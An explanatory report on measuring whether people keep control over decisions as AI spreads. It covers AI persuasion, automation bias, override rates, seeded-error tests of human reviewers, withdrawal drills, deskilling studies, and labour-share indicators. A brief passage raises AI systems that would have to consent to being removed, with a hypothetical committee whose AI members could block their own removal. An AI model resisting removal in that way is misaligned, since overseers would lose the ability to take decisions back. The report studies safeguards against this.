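Suppose that average support for the night bus in the hypothetical city is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the tool moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.70. Then *m* is 0.9 and the initial shift is 0.03. If residents give their original opinion a weight of 0.3, the average eventually rises by about 0.06. If they give it a weight of only 0.1, the average rises by about 0.14, to 0.54, so average opinion moves from against the bus to slightly in favour of it. In simulations on real social networks, where only some people used the tool, Tsirtsis and colleagues found long-run shifts up to 8.9 times as large as the initial one.

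The model probably exaggerates the danger in some ways. Its users take every edited post at face value and never learn to discount the tool's style, and the original opinions in the simulations were invented. The persuasion trials also suggest that most of the effect of a single conversation fades. But people who use a writing tool every day are influenced again each day. Even with monthly conversations, if each one moved opinion by two points and 40% of the effect survived from one month to the next, the total shift would grow to about 3.3 points.

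Researchers can sometimes find out why an AI system pushes many people in the same direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain other people's posts. Using the instructions to Grok that X had published, they collected 1,170 statements about 78 posts on abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's statements supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. The researchers then removed each of four guidelines in turn. Without the one that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. Few people reading a single explanation would have suspected that one guideline was affecting all the other explanations too, and outsiders could test this only because X had published the instructions.

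All these comparisons need people the AI has not influenced, who may become hard to find. If the hypothetical city's newspapers, teachers and campaigners all use the same model, even residents who have never opened the chatbot will pick up its slant. A trial would then measure only the effect of one more conversation, and could find almost no effect even if the model had changed the whole city's opinion. The city should survey residents before it introduces a chatbot, and ideally introduce it in some districts later than others, because it cannot recreate an uninfluenced population afterwards.

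## Does human approval show that a human decided?

Institutions that use AI often require a person to approve its output, and the law may treat that approval as the decision. Prisons in Catalonia use a statistical tool called RisCanvi to estimate how likely inmates are to reoffend. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, judges there consider that the prison administration makes the actual decision, so an inmate would find it very hard to appeal against the algorithm's result. But a signature shows only that somebody approved the result, not whether they studied the case for an hour or clicked a button without reading it.

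*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, uses "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people formally decide but mostly follow the system. Staff may lack the time or training to disagree, or fear the consequences of disagreeing if the system turns out to be right. The briefing recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. To follow this advice, an organisation has to find out how heavily its staff rely on the system.

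People may also approve wrong results because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The hypothetical councillors who never discuss a night bus because no draft mentions one make an error of omission.

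Two competent judges agree most of the time, so frequent agreement with a system is not enough to show automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a stricter measure. Researchers ask people for their own judgment, show them the system's output, and count how often they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. This excludes cases where the person would have been wrong anyway, but it works only if people record their judgment before they see the system's output.

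### Overrides, time and authority

Boudreaux told RAND that he would watch how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose the hypothetical city hires a reviewer to check how its AI system files residents' letters. The table shows how three different reviewers could handle 1,000 letters.

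| Hypothetical reviewer | Letters misfiled by the AI | Errors caught | Correct filings rejected | Overrides | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half the errors | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 (1%) | 10 |
| Catches a tenth of the errors | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 (1%) | 90 |
| Rejects 1% of filings at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 10 (1%) | 99 |

The override rate is 1% in every row, although the number of errors that get through ranges from 10 to 99. In general:

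override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

The city knows only the override rate, so it cannot work out the other three. Boudreaux cares more about trends than single figures, but trends are ambiguous too. If overrides fall from 2% to 1%, the system may be making half as many errors, or the reviewer may be catching half as many of them. A high override rate isn't reassuring either. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

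Some public agencies have reported that staff very rarely change an algorithm's decisions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which affected the help they could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of the profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. Officials and critics could each quote one of these figures to support their view of whether human oversight was working. Counsellors had to justify each change in writing, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes.

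The low override rate also did not reflect all of the counsellors' influence. The algorithm relied partly on answers that they entered after interviewing people. The 22 possible answers to what made it difficult to find work did not include homelessness, so for a homeless person some counsellors chose "too much competition" or a lack of job-search skills. These choices affected the score before the algorithm calculated it, so a record of overrides would not show them.

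Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, states that officers keep its score in 95% of cases. The figure is probably old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the software rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in 2022, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. One case cannot show whether officers would have judged better on their own, and The Star also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

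In Catalonia, an official told AlgorithmWatch that the staff who validate the results of RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether inmates will reoffend, agree with them in at least 95% of cases. A 2014 report found that the tool had classed only 57% of the inmates who did not reoffend as low risk, and that more than four in five of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These errors don't necessarily mean that the staff were careless. Nobody can know in advance who will reoffend, so the staff may not have been able to catch them. The tool has also changed since 2014, so these error rates may not apply to the current version.

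Review time is easier to interpret, at least when it is very short. Polish counsellors had to fill in 16 answers per person, and in December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per answer. In the hypothetical city, a 120-word letter takes about 30 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves 200 letters in 40 minutes could have read at most 80. A longer time would not prove that she had read them carefully, and a faster review is not always worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

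The AI's authority can grow without changing override rates or review times. The hypothetical reviewer might keep overriding 1% of filings and spending a minute on each while the city lets the same system also draft options that nobody checks. To detect this, the city would need a list of every task the system performs and who can reject each result.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A seeded-error test mixes known mistakes into an AI system's outputs to see whether human reviewers catch them. Security staff who screen X-ray images are already tested in a similar way. According to the EDPS briefing, software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells the screeners which ones they caught or missed. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing people who oversee AI the same way to find out whether they are rubber-stamping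 its decisions.

The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. A researcher in the hypothetical city could have two people carefully check a random sample of past letters, then model the planted errors on the mistakes they find. A night-bus request filed under existing routes would be more realistic than a pothole complaint filed under parks, which would be too easy to spot. Independent judges should first agree that the request is misfiled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so a test of a system that uses agents should include errors in its intermediate steps.

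Planted errors should also be rare, because people pay more attention when a system fails often. Reviewers can know that the city runs tests, but not when. Someone has to remove every planted error before it can affect a resident. The tests may make reviewers more careful, which is one reason X-ray screeners are tested this way. A good result would then show how well people review while the tests continue, and they might become less careful if the tests stopped.

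The researcher needs two scores:

detection rate = planted errors flagged ÷ all planted errors

false-alarm rate = correct items flagged ÷ all correct items

A reviewer who rejected everything would detect every error, so false alarms have to be counted along with the detection rate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that people with too little trust in AI, or too much confidence in themselves, sometimes override accurate results. Letters without a planted error can still contain a real one, so another person has to check any of these that the reviewer flags before they are counted as false alarms.

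Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study oversight. The theory separates people's ability to tell errors from correct results from their willingness to object. The usual measure of ability is:

d′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. Suppose one reviewer catches 50% of planted errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct letters, while a colleague catches 15% and wrongly flags 0.1%. Both have a d′ of about 2.05. The colleague recognises errors equally well but has to be much surer before objecting. Training the colleague to spot errors might therefore help less than assuring them that nobody will punish a mistaken objection.

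A test with only 20 planted errors can separate the reviewer who catches half the errors from the one who catches a tenth. The first would catch about ten and the second about two. If the city treats anyone who catches at least six as attentive, it will misjudge the first reviewer about 2% of the time and the second about 1% of the time.

The test also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine errors there are. Each reviewer caught 10 genuine errors in 1,000 letters. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones, dividing 10 by each reviewer's detection rate gives an estimate of 20 genuine errors for the reviewer who caught 50% of the planted errors and 100 for the one who caught 10%. The estimate is sensitive to luck, because catching three of the 20 planted errors instead of two would reduce it from 100 to 67.

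The city would need about 100 planted errors to estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 50% to 40% between two years, it would need about 390 in each year. The hypothetical council receives about 1,500 requests a year, so planting an error in one of every 50 would give it only 30 errors. With that many, the city could notice a collapse in attention but not a gradual decline, unless it pooled its results with other cities.

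The EDPS checklist recommends regularly testing staff with planted anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly they respond, but it sets no sample size or pass mark. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while tests of real oversight take a lot of resources. A city could reasonably save the larger tests for decisions that would be hard to undo.

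### How professionals respond to wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the loss on the affected ones was about 28 points. Nobody had to use the advice, but according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of the doctors did.

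*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that found a larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and even among very experienced ones it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

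These experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice improving people's answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with a baseline, in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below that baseline. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is when an independent reviewer would be most useful.

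Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI assistance more than doubled pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis. Accuracy fell in only 0.6% of observations after pathologists saw the AI's output, and only 0.2% met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Like override rates, these percentages depend on how often the AI was wrong. The 0.2% would represent one in 25 of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 5% of observations, but two in five if it was wrong in 0.5%.

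The type of study also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their jobs. The studies that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used paid online participants with little reason to check carefully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise warns that much oversight research consists of controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks. The hypothetical city should therefore test its own reviewers on their usual work before assuming they are as easily misled as the radiologists.

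### Noticing an error without acting on it

A reviewer may recognise an error and still approve it. One objection, in a comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that planted errors would catch many failures of oversight but miss those that come from an institution's incentives. Staff may fail to act because they worry about liability, or the institution may respond too slowly to a problem they have correctly identified.

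The Polish job centres show that this objection is serious. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. According to the EDPS briefing, some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. This is a case of anticipated reactions, because the ministry could keep overrides rare without rejecting any.

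Workload and loyalty can have a similar effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated data matching to demand repayment of welfare benefits, targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, and many processed the notices without proper review. The briefing also describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones. Interviews and workshops suggested that employees put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with these priorities may understand that a recommendation is unfair and still approve it because it suits her employer.

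*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child maltreatment hotline where some of the risk scores shown to staff were wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is better evidence of human judgment than an override rate because it shows that staff treated wrong scores differently from correct ones.

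A seeded-error test can take account of the objection by recording what happens after a reviewer notices an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the effectiveness of error detection as partly dependent on whether the available interventions work. Suppose a group of cities plants 100 errors and lets reviewers record doubts confidentially. The reviewers privately mark 60 errors and formally reject 30, and the cities correct 12 before the relevant meeting. A researcher who counted only rejections would conclude that reviewers missed 70 errors, when they missed 40 and noticed another 30 without formally rejecting them. The researcher would also overlook the 18 rejected errors that the cities failed to correct in time. To measure this delay safely, the researcher would leave each planted error in place until the last moment it could be removed without harming anyone.

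### Does the reviewer understand the system?

A reviewer who catches planted errors may still not know why the system makes mistakes. As with the councillors, a researcher can ask her to predict where the system will file new letters. Her score needs a baseline. If 40% of the hypothetical city's letters go under potholes, someone who always guesses potholes will be right 40% of the time, so a score of 45% would be unimpressive. Asking her which letters the system is likely to misfile would be more useful, because she could then spend more time on those.

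The researcher can also ask the person who approved a decision to explain it, but they may just repeat the system's explanation. The EDPS briefing describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Repeating a clear explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors copied from an AI in a real clinical setting. The researchers tried to distinguish notes written with AI assistance from notes written without it, and did hardly better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, although the notes could also be similar because the doctors ignored the AI or because it suggested what they would have written anyway. A more direct test would randomly assign reviewers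 to two groups and give each group the same recommendation but different reasons. If each group's explanations followed the reasons it had seen, even when reviewers claimed to have reached them independently, the explanations would not be entirely their own.

Finally, the researcher can ask the reviewer to name a plausible option that the system left out, then check her answer against the original letters. The researcher could also remove an option from the drafts and see whether she asks for it. The hypothetical reviewer has a fair chance of mentioning the night bus if she reads the letters, but will probably fail, however careful she is, if the city shows her only the finished drafts.

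## Could people take decisions back from AI?

Two hypothetical cities use the same AI system to sort letters and draft options, and both councils accept 98% of its drafts. In one city, clerks still prepare a council meeting without the system every few months, and the council can suspend it within a week. In the other, the clerks have left and nobody has drafted an option for years. Override rates, review times and coalition counts could be identical, but only the first council could realistically take decisions back. Measuring only how much people use AI therefore leaves out part of their collective agency.

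Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why people who had lost control might not get it back. The AI systems would have to give it up, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. At present, a city can switch off a sorting system without the system's consent. But the hypothetical transport committee that needs four votes out of five could not remove its two AI systems unless at least one of them voted for removal.

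Even ordinary software can be hard to remove. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that Britain's technology ministry ended some internal AI pilots to replace outdated systems faster, which it called "our most urgent task". Pilots are easy to end because little depends on them, but a successful AI system could become as hard to replace as the old software.

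### What a city would need

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark their capacity to restore human decision-making. This would mean maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", which for a council would include working committees and procedures for debate. A city could divide this capacity into five parts and test each one.

| What the hypothetical city needs | How to test it | Result |
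|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Lawyers check who may suspend the system, and how soon | The council may, after 90 days' notice |
| Skilled people | Staff sort 200 old letters and draft options from them | Two of six can do both |
| Records people can read | A new employee uses the files to find out how the city handled 50 past requests | She succeeds with 31 |
| An affordable alternative | The city counts the hours it would need without the system | 48 hours a week, with 20 available |
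| Agreement to act | Councillors vote on working without the system for a month | Seven of nine agree |

An average of these results would mean little, because the city needs all five parts. Excellent clerks are no use if the vendor can veto a suspension. Some weaknesses matter less than others because they can be fixed. With ninety days' notice, the hypothetical city could train more staff, but missing records may be gone for good.

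Replacing an AI system can become harder even if the city keeps all its old staff. The hypothetical council receives about 29 requests a week, which a clerk could sort in about five hours at ten minutes each. If residents' own AI assistants lead them to send ten times as many requests, sorting them would take about 48 hours. Giving the job back to the old clerk would then not restore the old arrangement. The city might have to read a random sample of the requests or use simpler software that its staff understand.

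Whether people would agree to stop using AI is probably the hardest part to test, because councillors can approve a one-month trial without being willing to give up the system permanently. Both the willingness and the ability to stop may also depend on what others do. A company that could manage without AI might still refuse to stop while its rivals kept using it. A single city might cope by hiring retired clerks, but if fifty cities tried this at once, they would compete for the same people.

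### A month without the system

In a withdrawal drill, an institution works without its AI for a set period. The hypothetical city could do this for four weeks while the system keeps running with its output hidden from staff and councillors. This would let the city compare its own options with the system's afterwards, and restore the service quickly in an emergency. The city would also have to block other AI tools, since staff might otherwise paste the letters into a chatbot.

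The researcher would record:

- how long letters wait, and how much overtime staff work;
- which requests reach the agenda, and which of them the system's hidden list leaves out;
- how many planted errors staff catch;
- which tasks they postpone, send to contractors or abandon;
- whose absence would bring the work to a halt;
- whether councillors propose or decide anything they would not have considered before.

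Such a drill is a planned version of the episodes Lukes looked for, in which people's behaviour changes when power over them relaxes. It could restore some control as well as measure it, because a clerk in the hypothetical city who reads the letters might notice the night bus. The city should decide in advance what standard of service it could accept, since staff need not match the system's speed if residents can tolerate waiting three weeks for a reply instead of one.

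Governments have occasionally created something like a drill by accident, as when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) mentions research that estimated the ban's effect from programmers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The ban affected experienced and inexperienced programmers differently, so a city running a drill should record results separately for long-serving staff and newcomers.

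### Do experts lose their skills?

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp-detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

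This is close to what a drill would measure, but AI may not have caused the decline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients differed and that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed.

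Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and adjusted for patients' age and sex. They explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. That gap could be due to chance, but detection should have risen if the tool helps as much as earlier trials suggested. The patients or the working conditions had therefore probably changed too.

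*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that is closer to a drill. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
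|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. The estimate for the experienced doctors is precise enough that a lasting decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. But AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

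The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, a city's staff would perform worse in their first week without AI than a few months later.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that a decline in unaided performance is not necessarily harmful. People who have a reliable tool may practise one part of a job less and pay more attention to the rest. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of practice with AI off. In their reply, the Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating. That seems right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly describes the field evidence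 for deskilling as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings.

### Do newcomers still learn?

An institution can lose a skill even if none of its members do. Suppose ten clerks in the hypothetical city can sort letters by hand, 15% of them leave each year, and their replacements only learn to use the AI system. After five years, four or five of the original clerks remain. They may sort as well as they ever did, but the city has lost at least half its capacity to sort by hand. It therefore matters whether people who start out with AI also learn to work without it.

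Several randomised trials suggest that people may not be able to take decisions back from AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who never had an AI tutor, those given a basic GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

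*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people. Some participants could use an AI assistant that had access to the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning. In the largest trial, those who lost the AI then solved 71% of fraction problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked unaided throughout. In the reading trial, the scores were 76% and 89%, and those who lost the AI also skipped more questions. The participants had used AI for only a few minutes, took the test immediately, and earned nothing extra for correct answers. Some may have done worse because they were annoyed at losing the AI, rather than because they were less able.

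In a small trial, Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. InfoQ (2026) reports that there were 52 participants, mostly junior engineers. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that people need to supervise AI. Participants who used AI to ask about concepts did much better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn in the first place.

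Other trials found no such harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates the same limited time to study a technical topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve. Those who had used AI did no worse on follow-up questions without it than those who had not, and the less educated participants did slightly better.

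These results differ partly because the researchers set people different tasks. Liu and colleagues' assistant could supply the answer, and most people in their largest trial said they used it mainly for that. The undergraduates more often asked AI to explain things, and both they and the Argentine adults could earn more by doing well. A city could apply this by having new clerks sort some letters themselves before they see the AI's categories. None of these trials followed people through years of work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also reports research that tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that AI raised their homework scores but lowered their exam scores. That research covered a much longer period than the trials, but the students did not receive AI at random, so it is weaker evidence that AI caused the changes.

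A city cannot judge how well its staff would work without AI from what they produce with it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who solved logic puzzles with AI did worse once they had to work alone, so their earlier scores overstated what they could do without help.

### Public algorithms that governments withdrew

Governments have sometimes taken decisions back. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused, cancelled or banned automated systems. In 31 of these cases, the system was already in use. Officials' doubts that a system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions, criticism or protest by civil society to 26, critical reporting to 24 and legal action to 19. Several of these factors often contributed to the same decision.

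In 2020, the Dutch government stopped using SyRI, a system that combined official data to flag people for possible benefit fraud, after a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The Los Angeles police ended two predictive policing programmes that local campaigners had opposed for years. Britain's Home Office dropped an algorithm that helped decide visa applications before a legal challenge from campaigners, who called it racist, went to court.

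In these cases, campaigners had learned that the system existed, unlike the hypothetical residents who want a night bus, and courts or officials had the authority to stop it. The work could also continue without the software, because police forces had patrolled and visa officers had assessed applications before it arrived. When the Polish job centres stopped profiling unemployed people in 2019, their work could continue too, because their counsellors had been interviewing people all along.

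A legal order to stop a system can also be hard to reverse. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority ruled against a tool that the public employment service had designed to assess people's job prospects. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the service won in court more than five years later, but by then it had deleted the data and could not revive the project. A city that suspends its AI should therefore keep the system's settings and records where the law allows, in case it later decides to resume using it.

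These cases cannot show how easily governments withdraw AI in general. Redden and colleagues looked for cancellations, so their list leaves out systems that survived protests and systems too embedded for anyone to try removing. Sixty-one successes would be reassuring out of 70 attempts, but not out of 700. The researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, which probably made public scandals easier to find than quiet cancellations. More than half the cases concerned policing and law, and 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, when there was little or nothing to remove.

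A better study would start with a register of every system a government uses in a given year. Researchers would record each later attempt to withdraw a system, how long the attempt took, what replaced the system and whether the system came back. Redden and colleagues note that such registers were missing when they did their research.

### What a drill can get wrong

A short drill can overstate how well an institution would manage without AI. Staff who know the AI will return in four weeks may work late, postpone difficult cases and reuse drafts it has already written. A drill can also understate their capacity, because people who are out of practice may improve quickly. The hypothetical city should therefore examine each week's results separately.

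| Letters the hypothetical staff handle on time | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff relearn the work | 50% | 65% | 75% | 80% | 67.5% |
| Staff rely on overtime | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 67.5% |

The two groups have the same average, but the first could probably carry on without the system and the second could not. An unannounced drill would reveal more about readiness for a sudden failure, but less about what staff could do with three months' notice. A drill in one office may also succeed only because other departments still use AI to prepare the information that office needs.

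Drills in which people work without AI can cause harm if the AI does the job better. A hospital should not risk missing cancers just to test its doctors, so it may have to use simulations or old cases. Even a city office might exempt urgent letters from its drill, but the drill would then leave out some of the most important work.

Finally, an institution can fail a drill because it has lost a skill it no longer needs, such as filing letters on index cards. The hypothetical city only needs to be able to do the job in some acceptable way and recognise when the system is doing it badly. It may not need to do the job by hand if it can switch to a competitor's system. Switching would end its dependence on one vendor, but wouldn't fix a flaw that both systems share. Someone on the staff would also still have to be able to tell which system was better.

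## What do society-wide indicators show, and what do they miss?

A whole country can't practise working without AI for a month, as a city can. For larger systems, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that researchers could follow for years. In the economy, these are the shares of output that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, researchers would track how much of what people widely read, watch and hear comes mainly from AI. In politics, they would track how well democratic mechanisms such as voting work, and how complex legislation is, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

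Most of these indicators record what AI does. Only one, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms, directly concerns whether people can still change what happens to them, and it is probably the hardest to measure. Kulveit and colleagues ask how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, but leave the question open.

### Labour's share of output

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. If institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, a falling labour share may be a sign that institutions need that work less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labour share of American businesses outside farming was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national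 income falls to a new low*, shows it at 66.2% in late 1960.

Most of that fall came too early for recent AI to have caused it. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the labor share stayed around 63% for much of the post-war period and began a long decline in the early 2000s. It fell again after the pandemic, to 1.6 percentage points below its previous level, but it had also fallen during earlier recoveries from recession. As in the two previous recessions, the post-pandemic decline happened within industries and did not result from a shift towards industries that employ few people.

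The economists did not test for AI, and we would also expect a decline within industries if firms were replacing staff with software. Their comparison shows that the decline can be explained without AI, but it doesn't show that AI played no part. A better test would compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms in the same industry that adopted it late.

Researchers can also break the labour share into parts:

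labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in American businesses rose 3.5%, output per hour rose 2.1%, and the price of output rose 4.7%. These figures imply that the labour share fell to about 97% of its level a year earlier. If prices had risen by only 1.4%, the share would hardly have changed. Output per hour grew at about its average rate since 1947, so there was no surge in productivity to attribute to AI. Most of the fall occurred because prices rose faster than pay, which could happen for many reasons, including a jump in the price of oil.

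Early figures also change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series updated in November, shows a 1.8% fall over the same year. That series excludes farms, but farms are too small a part of the economy to explain much of the difference, so revisions probably account for most of it. In the third quarter the share was 1.6% lower than a year before, a drop of less than one percentage point.

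AI's share of output is harder to measure because national accounts don't record it separately. If the hypothetical city replaces a clerk with a software subscription, a payment to the vendor replaces the clerk's wage. Part of that payment goes to the vendor's engineers and counts as labour income. The rest covers computers, electricity and profit, and someone would have to decide how much of it to attribute to AI.

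### A share of what?

Several different figures for American workers' share of income appeared in 2026.

| Workers' income | Share of what | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits, with an estimate for the self-employed | Output of nonfarm businesses | 52.8% (second quarter) |
| Wages, according to the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative | National income | 54.7% (second quarter) |
| Employees' pay and benefits | Gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter) |
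| Wages | GDP | 41.2% (published by August) |

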